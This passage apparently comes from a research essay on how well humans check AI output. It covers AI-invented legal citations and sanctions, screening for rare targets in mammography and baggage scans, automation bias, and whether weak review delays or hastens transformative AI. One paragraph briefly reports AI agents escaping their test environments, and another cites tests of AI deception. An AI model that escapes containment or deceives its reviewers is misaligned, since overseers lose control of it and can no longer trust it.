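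Growth seems to have slowed. Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Part of that fall may disappear as late entries arrive. The totals imply that about 230 decisions from before 2026 entered the database only after the December count. But Charlotin also added only about three or four cases a day between mid-October and late November, compared with about five a day over the previous nine months, so the slowdown is probably real. (It could also reflect one person's stamina. In December Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much".)

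Charlotin mostly credits better AI models for the fall. Lawyers may also be checking more, or opponents may be missing errors that have become subtler. In the formula for escaped errors, better models lower the error rate and more checking lowers the miss rate, but opponents missing errors lowers neither. The database doesn't show how much each explanation contributed, because it doesn't include errors that signers catch before filing. For example, 2,000 invented citations would escape whether AI tools produced 100,000 and lawyers caught 98% of them, or the tools produced 4,000 and lawyers caught half.

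No one knows how many filings AI helped to write, either. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. If AI drafting is still spreading while the number of cases falls, detected errors per AI-assisted filing must be falling even faster.

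Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides the 955 US cases known at the time by about 40 million lawsuits filed since 2023, which gives one documented case per 41,000 lawsuits. Charlotin likewise thinks there are not many cases "all things considered". The ratio shows that courts rarely write about the problem, but it understates how often the problem occurs, as Clio acknowledges, because some bad citations get past both the opponent and the judge. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, for example, the court did not establish whether a brief contained invented material, but Charlotin's citation checker, PelAIkan, found at least two invented items and several misrepresentations in it.

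Researchers can count invented references more completely in scientific papers, because they can look up references in bulk without waiting for someone to complain. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Readers of a paper have less reason to check its references than an opposing lawyer has to check a brief, so invented references may last longer in science than in court.

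### Who gets caught

Most people in the database had no lawyer. Of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill counted in October 2026, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In the United Kingdom, 64% of the 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) involved people representing themselves and 18% involved lawyers. Many people without lawyers can't afford the commercial databases that lawyers use to look up cases, and may not know that AI invents cases. Their errors are weak evidence about whether trained reviewers can keep up.

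In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn analysed 114 US cases, decided between June 2023 and October 2025, in which lawyers submitted filings containing AI errors. Half of the 129 law firms and public offices involved were lawyers practising alone, and another 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The errors came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%. Only 34 decisions named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. There were nine mentions of tools from Westlaw or Lexis, which supply much of the profession's legal research.

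Pfefferkorn's figures cover only lawyers who were caught, so they don't show that small firms check less carefully. Small firms may file more of the briefs that contain AI research, or face opponents who look harder for errors. Still, the figures are consistent with small firms having less time and money for checking. A lawyer working alone has no junior colleague to check citations and may not pay for the best research tools.

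### Where the check failed

In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a large law firm that had advised OpenAI on deploying AI safely, filed an emergency motion containing invented citations in a bankruptcy case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* reproduces the firm's letter of apology to the court. Before getting access to AI tools, the firm's lawyers had to complete two training modules with the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". Somebody did not follow that rule, and the firm's separate procedure for reviewing citations also missed the errors. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them.

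The letter doesn't state whether the citation reviewers looked up the invented cases. It does state that they missed other errors that seem to have come from people rather than AI. This suggests that the review was weak in general, not that unusually convincing AI text fooled the reviewers.

In 2025, a lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to lawyers at K&L Gates without telling them where the research came from. They used it in the brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. The K&L Gates lawyers had reason to think that a colleague had already done the research, just as the Linux maintainer in the previous section thought that a trusted developer had written the code.

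Some people may not know they are using AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an invented case. The reference reportedly came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. A rule requiring lawyers to verify AI output does little for someone who mistakes such an answer for an ordinary search result.

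Other lawyers knew about the errors and still did not check properly. In a New York foreclosure appeal, the opening brief cited six cases that did not exist, and the opposing lawyer pointed this out. According to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the side that filed the brief then blamed formatting errors in papers that cited more invented cases. It later admitted "a serious error" in a reply brief that added still more, for a total of 23.

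In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer used AI to revise a brief and didn't verify the citations afterwards. When the other side complained about invented quotations, the lawyer filed a correction the next day. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. Anyone who had opened the decisions to fix the quotations would probably have noticed that the descriptions were wrong too.

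Judges have made the same mistake. In 2025, Senate Judiciary Committee chair Chuck Grassley criticised two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings. Both said that their staff had used AI and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. The losing side has good reason to read a ruling closely, even though a judge has no opponent in the ordinary sense.

### Checks that nobody made

Vigilance research does not explain most of these failures, because the lawyers mostly never looked up the citations. In Mackworth's experiment, people missed jumps of the clock hand while they were watching it.

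Invented citations weren't rare enough to make lawyers who checked for them less vigilant. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. GPT-5.1, which had the highest recent error rate, invented or garbled 6.57% of its citations. If errors are independent, a lawyer who looked up every citation in that model's drafts would find at least one bad citation in 74% of drafts with 20 citations.

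The number of errors per filing supports the same conclusion. A reviewer whose attention lapses should miss some invented cases and catch others. But in one Texas case that Bloomberg Government describes, the only real case cited in the lawyer's brief was the one the opposing lawyer had supplied.

The database is probably a skewed sample, which weakens this argument. A brief full of invented cases is much more likely to attract attention than one with a single altered quotation, so the database probably overrepresents filings that nobody checked. Lawyers who read every case but overlook one wrong sentence may rarely appear in it.

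Some lawyers skip checking citations, even though the check takes only 40 minutes for a 20-citation brief. Pfefferkorn found that in many cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can be wrong. That is over-trust in Lijo's sense, and accurate information should reduce it. It can't be the whole explanation, because Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers had received that information. Pfefferkorn also points to heavy caseloads, trust in colleagues and support staff, and illness or family duties that compete with work. Much of this evidence comes from what lawyers said after a judge confronted them, when they had good reason to present themselves as overworked rather than indifferent. Belanger (2025), in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have*, reviewed 23 such cases and found the same few excuses recurring among lawyers who hoped to avoid the harshest penalties.

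### Relying on the other signer

When several people share a duty, each may do less because the others are there. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, and it fits several of the court cases, where one lawyer researches and another signs, or one firm drafts and another files. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken rules of professional conduct over a brief with invented authorities. One was the local counsel, who files in a court on behalf of colleagues from elsewhere. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that this lawyer received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility for it. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

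That outcome seems fair to the person involved, but it also shows that the last signature can mean very little. Someone who gets a brief shortly before the deadline can either sign it largely on trust or delay a filing the client needs.

Adding a second reviewer helps a great deal if both work as carefully as they would alone. Two people who each independently catch 80% of errors will catch 96% together. But if each relies on the other and catches only 50%, together they catch 75%, fewer than one person working at 80%. Each has to catch at least about 55% for the pair to match that person. In Skitka's experiment with simulated cockpits, a second person made no detectable difference, which suggests that relying on a partner can greatly reduce the benefit of a second reviewer.

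Court cases can't show how common these failures are among lawyers, because a filing that a second signer corrected leaves no public record. Half of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample had only one lawyer, so sharing responsibility with colleagues can't explain most of the failures there. A firm could reduce the risk by assigning one named person to open every cited case and record which passage supports the argument. Recorded passages are harder to fake than a ticked box, and the signer could check a few of them more quickly than repeating the whole review.

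Opposing lawyers are a more independent check than a colleague because they gain by finding errors, but they still aren't dependable. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports a case in which lawyers on both sides had used AI. Boies Schiller caught Sullivan & Cromwell's errors, but it had filed AI errors of its own the year before and later missed some in a filing by its co-counsel in another case.

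### Whether sanctions change behavior

Penalties have grown. In April 2025 a New York magistrate judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. By December, a federal court in Oregon had fined one lawyer $15,500, and an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay the opposing firm a combined $59,500. The largest figure for a US lawyer in Vaquill's count is $110,204, including the other side's legal fees.

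These are exceptions. Among the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 158 carried a monetary penalty or fee award, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. Many of the rest ended with a warning or an order to explain. Judges sometimes deliberately limit the consequences. A Los Angeles judge ordered a lawyer for the insurer State Farm to pay $999.99, one cent below the amount that would have required a notice to the State Bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

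Cases involving US lawyers in the database rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Liu and colleagues note that an Indiana court had already concluded in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". But AI use was growing quickly at the same time, so cases could have multiplied even if sanctions had made each lawyer more careful. Repeat offenders are also ambiguous evidence about deterrence. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case, including one whom courts criticised four times in 30 days, but they may have filed the later briefs before anyone noticed the errors in the first.

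As with the bonuses in the contracting paradox, sanctions should work less well as AI improves. Suppose a two-minute lookup costs a lawyer $10 in time, and the lawyer loses $3,000 if a court finds an invented case. If 6.57% of citations are false, a lookup is worth the money when the chance of detection is above about 5%. If only 0.5% are false, that chance has to exceed about 67%. Lawyers who are caught often lose more than this, since they can also lose clients or be suspended, and they have a duty to their clients regardless of any fine.

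Courts also punish lawyers for how they behave after the error. In 2026 two federal appeals courts wrote that lawyers might have received lighter sanctions, or probably would have, if they had been open about using AI. This encourages lawyers to admit errors quickly, which limits the harm. It does less to make them check before filing, because it reduces the penalty for lawyers who apologise.

### Software that checks citations

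Boredom and time pressure don't affect software, so citation checking is an obvious job to automate. Liu and colleagues tested this by inserting five kinds of errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5, with access to legal databases and web search, caught 82.8% of the errors overall.

| Error | What a checker needs | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A database search | 100% |
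| The reference leads to a different case from the one named | A database search | 97.1% |
| The quotation does not match the opinion | The opinion's text | 82.6% |
| A real case does not support the point | The opinion's text and legal judgment | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | The official page numbers | 18.2% |

The agent did badly on page numbers because free databases often leave them out. It also found more than ten citation errors that lawyers had made in real briefs before language models were available. In their summary of the results, Liu and colleagues don't report how often the agent objected to sound citations, which matters a good deal for whether busy lawyers would keep using it. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so current systems may do better on the harder categories.

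Nobody has shown that such tools reduce errors in actual filings. A lawyer has to run them, and lawyers who skip a two-minute lookup may skip this step too. Courts could avoid this problem by checking every filing when it arrives, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Specialist legal software can also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an article by Magesh and colleagues in which AI legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. In January 2026 a California judge declined to punish a lawyer whose invented citation had come from Bloomberg Law, because the mistake was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

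Checkers would also change which errors people have to find. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for something it doesn't support will pass a database search, and may pass a quick skim if it concerns a related area of law.

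Suppose AI drafts contain 100 errors: 60 invented cases, 20 false quotations and 20 real cases that do not support the argument. At the rates in the table, the checker catches all the invented cases and misses about seven of the other 40 errors. To find those seven, a lawyer has to read the cited opinions closely, which takes much longer than confirming that a case exists, and has to do it after the checker has marked most of the citations as fine.

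## Screening for rare targets in hospitals and airports

Most lawyers check citations as one task among many, but radiologists who read mammograms and security officers who watch baggage scanners search for rare targets for a living. Their employers have spent decades trying to keep them good at it. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer. That is close to the 0.5% error rate the example firm reaches later, so breast screening offers some of the best evidence on how much trained people catch when targets are that rare.

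### How many cancers readers miss

The same review puts the share of cancers that screening misses at 20–30%, and *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) cites a range of 10–30%. The estimates vary partly because nobody knows at the time of screening which women have cancer. Screening programmes count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, but some of these tumours grew after the screening. In *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme*, Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues (1989) re-examined 158 interval cancers from ten years of screening in a Dutch city. They judged that the programme had missed 26% of them through technical or human error. Another 58% had shown no suspicious sign on the earlier mammogram, and 16% did not show on an X-ray even at diagnosis.

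Counts of interval cancers also omit tumours that readers miss at one screening and find at the next. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from European breast imaging specialists, reports that 30–50% of cancers were already visible on the previous mammogram. Hindsight probably inflates that figure, because a reviewer who knows where the tumour is will notice fainter signs. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* describes the signs on earlier mammograms as ranging from minor, harmless-looking findings to obvious misses.

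### Planted cancers in a working clinic

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital over nine months (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. The additions raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers, or 30%.

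Six of them later read all 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in a three-hour laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were not too faint to see. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance.

A stricter criterion would explain only part of the gap. If the laboratory readers had changed only how much evidence they required, so that their false alarms fell to 20%, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers. The rest of the gap could come from less thorough searching or from any other difference between a busy clinic and a quiet laboratory. Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists should, if anything, have tried harder with patients they believed were real. The researchers could not test both cancer rates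 in the same setting, because radiologists in a clinic would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and reading thousands of normal cases in a laboratory would take far too long.

The clinic figure is based on only 50 cancers, so the true miss rate there could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. Even 44% is well below the 70% in the example firm's bad case. Trained specialists reading real cases at 1% prevalence caught most of the cancers, including some that other readers had already missed.

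### Fake weapons in baggage scans

Airports routinely use *threat image projection*, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag and immediately shows the officer whether they caught it. This makes targets more common, gives officers feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures their performance. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many airports, under EU rules, officers who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they can screen again.

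Officers caught 88% of projected threats at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. Measuring detection this way does not require planting threats in a large share of images. At another airport, described below, only about one image in 45 contained a projected threat. At that ratio, the example firm would add about 2,200 planted errors to its 100,000 monthly outputs. Reviewing those errors would take roughly 190 hours, compared with 2,800 at the ratio used in Becker and colleagues' letter searches.

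However, a hit rate on projected threats can be badly misleading. Peltier and Becker cite a report that baggage screeners missed as many as 95% of targets. That figure comes from undercover tests in the United States in 2015, in which agents tried to carry mock weapons and explosives past the whole checkpoint, including the officers who search passengers by hand. Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. But an airport that looked only at projected threats could believe that it catches nearly nine in ten weapons while missing most of those that people have carefully hidden.

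The stored images are also sometimes unconvincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 of them. The officers judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray, but in 8% of those projected onto bags. An officer who learns to spot the flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons. Yin and colleagues' scheme of paid seeded errors would have to avoid the same weakness.

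It is hard to show that threat image projection helps officers find real bombs, because officers encounter too few to measure their detection rate. An employer that plants errors in AI output can test its method more easily, because even a 0.5% error rate produces 500 real errors in 100,000 outputs a month. An independent audit of a sample could show whether reviewers who catch more planted errors also catch more real ones.

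### Time at the screen

EU rules also limit officers to 20 minutes of continuous screening, after which they take a 10-minute break or change tasks. The limit seems to rest on vigilance experiments like Mackworth's, not on research on baggage screening. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had officers screen simulated bags for an hour and found no drop in performance with or without breaks.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested longer screening sessions at an international airport for four months. In the study, 22 officers screened for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 kept to about 20. Both groups caught about 86% of the fake threats projected into the X-ray images. In the longer sessions, the hit rate held steady when officers had few or an average number of images to inspect each minute, but fell over time when they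 had many. Officers under heavy load worked faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search.

An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues summarise, found the same pattern. When officers inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, but it did not fall at a slower pace.

The officers in the four-month study could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged about 35 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of forcing someone to screen for an hour. It does suggest that an organisation reviewing AI output should worry more about items per minute than about hours per shift. The organisation should also choose its reviewers carefully, because differences between individual officers explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as time on task, workload,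 date and time of day combined.

### Two readers, or one reader with planted targets

Breast screening programmes in several countries have more than one person read each mammogram. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each one, and a third decides when they disagree. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites laboratory work by Wolfe and others in which adding a second searcher did little to reduce the misses caused by rarity, because when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

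The paper's own experiments tested whether the second reader's time would be better spent on planted targets. In one arrangement, two people separately searched every image. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved was used to search extra images that all contained a target. These planted images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and participants knew why the images had been added.

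People with planted targets probably found more of the real ones. But when the targets were fuzzy discs meant to resemble tumours, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better than with two people. The researchers advised against a clinical trial. They tested only seven pairs of initial searchers in each experiment, most of them students, so they could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. In breast screening, a false alarm means calling a healthy woman back for tests. Planted errors still look reasonable where a false alarm does little harm, as when a reviewer can settle a doubt about an AI's citation in a minute.

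### Learning about misses years later

Breast screening programmes eventually learn of many of the cancers they miss, because the patients fall ill or come back for another mammogram. European guidelines and the Norwegian programme's manual therefore recommend reviewing earlier mammograms regularly. But knowing about misses may not reduce them. In Nijmegen, missed cancers did not become less common over the ten years that Peeters and colleagues studied.

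Recorded outcomes let a screening programme compare one way of reviewing with another. Without them, nobody could have known whether it was safe to replace a second radiologist with AI.

### AI decides who gets a second reader

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI-supported mammography screening with 105,934 women between 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. For half of the women, an AI system first scored the mammogram, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results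 after two years of follow-up.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

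Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. They found one cancer per 181 readings, compared with one per 419 in the other group. The workload figures imply that at most about 15% of women in the AI group had more than one reading.

The trial's evidence is less certain for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but did not show that AI reduced the rate.

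Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the published rates imply only 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Some may be slow tumours that would never have caused harm, but 53 of the 76 were invasive, so they are unlikely to all be harmless. If so, the two radiologists in the standard group missed many cancers that are not reflected in their 73.8% sensitivity.

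A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial does not show that AI can screen without people. Better allocation of the second reader and marks on suspicious areas may each have helped, but the results do not separate their effects. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* also raises the possibility that sorting mammograms by risk shifts readers' judgment, because cancers become common in one pile (and, by the same logic, even rarer in the other). Any harm in the low-risk pile was not large enough to outweigh the overall benefit.

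The Royal College of Radiologists warns that AI tools for breast screening will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The warning appears in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, its response to a British trial of such tools called EDITH.

### Deliberately wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, while seeing suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

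| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the AI was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes this as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine, but warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the experiment used no real AI system. Neighbouring grades can also lead to the same decision about recalling the patient, so a wrong grade does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. The experiment compared good advice with bad advice, so it does not show how the radiologists would have graded the 12 difficult mammograms without any advice.

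In a later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, with and without AI marks. When the AI marked something harmless, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% to 23%. It fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings. The experiment concerns false alarms, so it does not show that very experienced readers also notice what the AI misses.

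According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. Pathologists also followed wrong advice on hard cases, although the tool improved their results overall. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) notes that there is little direct evidence from real breast imaging work.

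These results are compatible with MASAI. Suppose readers without AI find 74 of 100 cancers. An AI then marks 85 of the 100, and readers find 90% of the marked cancers but only 30% of the unmarked ones. They now find 81 in total, although they miss most of what the AI misses. A hospital would be right to adopt that system. But its radiologists would no longer be much of a safeguard against the AI's mistakes, and the hospital could not tell this from the total number of cancers found.

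### Colonoscopy after doctors got used to AI

AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, calls the clinician the "final filter" for AI output and lists loss of skill among the risks. Few studies have measured this loss. The best known concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. It compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

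The drop is large enough to matter, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it cannot establish that AI caused the drop. A change in patients or workload between the two periods could have contributed. The study also could not count the growths that doctors missed, only the patients in whom they found one. Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have looked less carefully once they were used to having help. Regular practice without AI should help in either case, but doctors who had only become less careful would probably recover faster.

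### What other reviewers would need

A firm could copy double reading, but it would be expensive. Suppose that a reviewer catches 70% of errors in 100,000 outputs, 0.5% of which are wrong, and that a second reviewer independently catches 70% of those that remain. The second reading takes about 8,300 hours and stops 105 errors, or one for every 79 hours. If an AI could pick out 15% of outputs containing 60% of the errors, a second reading of only those outputs would take 1,250 hours and stop 63 errors, or one for every 20 hours. Health services pay for the second reader because a missed cancer can be fatal. Few firms would pay for one to check a routine report, and the cheaper version needs an AI that can identify where it is likely to be wrong, which the AI in Xu and colleagues' tests of deception did not do.

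Radiologists and security officers also train to find specific targets and are tested on whether they can. Usually, nobody has measured what share of errors a developer catches when approving an agent's commands, or a solicitor catches when signing an AI-assisted brief. Planting errors would be the easiest remedy to borrow, since it requires no second reviewer or years of follow-up. An occasional undercover test, designed by someone trying to get an error through, would show whether the planted errors had become too easy to catch.

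A fixed list of targets will be harder to draw up for reviewers of AI output, because the errors of AI systems change with every new model, while a cancer or a gun looks much the same from one year to the next. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes an experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for the small white nodules of lung cancer. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla to one set of scans, and 20 of the 24 radiologists did not report it.

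## Whether weaker human review delays or hastens transformative AI

*Transformative AI* usually means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Weaker human review could delay its arrival, because the errors that reviewers miss do damage and make people cautious, or hasten it, because people who check less get more work out of the AI. No study has measured how review affects the arrival date, so any answer is an inference from narrower evidence and depends on what counts as arrival.

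### What counts as arrival

Some milestones concern what AI can do alone. Katja Grace and colleagues, who have surveyed thousands of AI researchers, asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Human review has almost no direct effect on this milestone, since the machines in the question have no reviewer.

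Other milestones concern the work AI does. A system that could do an accountant's whole job has no effect on them until firms let it do that work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, an OpenAI test of AI models on professional tasks, point out that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. Human review is one such procedure, so it can slow AI's adoption or allow it.

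A milestone can also concern AI's effects on economic growth or on AI research itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses systems "capable of fully building their own successors". Having AI do more work doesn't guarantee progress towards such milestones, because errors that reviewers miss can offset the gains. If AI speeds up AI research, review can also affect capability indirectly, because whatever helps or hinders AI's use in laboratories shifts the date when machines can do everything unaided.

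### How escaped errors could slow adoption

Weaker human review could delay transformative AI by letting through costly errors. A firm that has lost money from a few serious errors may restrict AI to low-stakes work until the AI is reliable enough to use without human review.

In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo reanalyses, consultants did a business task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and answered correctly 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% of them were right. Dividing the time saved by the extra errors, Lijo calculates that GPT-4 saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than about 47 minutes to fix. Few wrong answers to a client can be fixed that quickly, so a firm that measured both speed and errors would not use GPT-4 for such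 tasks.

Visible failures can also shift an AI company's staff toward safety work. In July 2026, OpenAI had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that safety and alignment work at OpenAI, measured in workweeks, rose 77% from January through September. OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of the incident. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped their test environments. These were containment failures rather than errors that a reviewer missed, but they suggest that AI failures can lead to lawsuits and take up researchers' time.

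Institutions that can't check everything may also ration what they accept. Naito reports that in 2025 the preprint server arXiv stopped taking computer-science review and position papers that had not passed peer review, and that in 2026 it limited each submitter to two submissions a month. A limit like that holds back good AI-assisted work along with bad. Naito also points out that correct outputs create work. Someone has to revise the treatment plan or write the software patch that a finding requires, and this work grows with the number of findings an institution accepts.

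So far, though, failures have not led to a general retreat from AI. Lawyers kept filing invented citations after years of publicity and fines. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Errors that reviewers missed may have slowed adoption in particular firms, or kept total use lower than it would have been, but total user numbers cannot show this.

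### The speed limit that honest review sets

Effective review also slows AI down. In Patwardhan and colleagues' study, experts in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do each of the 220 published tasks by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced a draft in about four and a half minutes, 90 times as fast.

The picture changes when an expert has to review the draft and redo the task if the draft isn't good enough. The average time is then

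time with AI = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time the model takes, R the time for review, H the time to do the task by hand and w the share of drafts that are good enough. Review took 109 minutes. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's 39% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues used that figure for w. The total comes to about 360 minutes, so the expert works only 1.12 times as fast as by hand. Asking for a fresh draft each time one fails raises this to 1.39. With the older GPT-4o, whose drafts won 12.5% of the time, experts who tried it once were slower than if they had never used it.

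Lijo uses the same figures to calculate the maximum speedup. Even if every draft were perfect, the expert would still spend 113.5 minutes on each task, so the work could go at most 404 ÷ 113.5 ≈ 3.6 times as fast. A more accurate model can't raise that limit, but halving the review time would raise it to about 6.8.

Running more agents doesn't help either, because a single agent already produces far more than its reviewer can read. GPT-5 could write 24 more drafts in the time an expert takes to review one. Yet more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week, according to Johnston and colleagues.

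The 3.6 ceiling is approximate. Patwardhan and colleagues used the time taken by graders who had not seen the task before and were comparing two or more pieces of work. A practised reviewer with one draft might be quicker. But the graders were deciding which piece was better, which may take less time than finding every error that matters. Professionals' own work is often reviewed too. If that review also took 109 minutes, the fair comparison would be between 513 minutes and 113.5, and the ceiling would rise to about 4.5.

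A ceiling of this size wouldn't rule out transformative AI. If most professionals produced three or four times as much, the economy would change enormously. But the change would be much smaller than a 90-fold difference in raw speed suggests, and the obvious way to get the rest of the speed is to review less.

### How rubber-stamping could speed things up

An expert who skims each perfect draft for 10 minutes, instead of reviewing it for 109, works about 28 times as fast as they would by hand. The AI is then working almost autonomously, even if the organisation's rules still require review.

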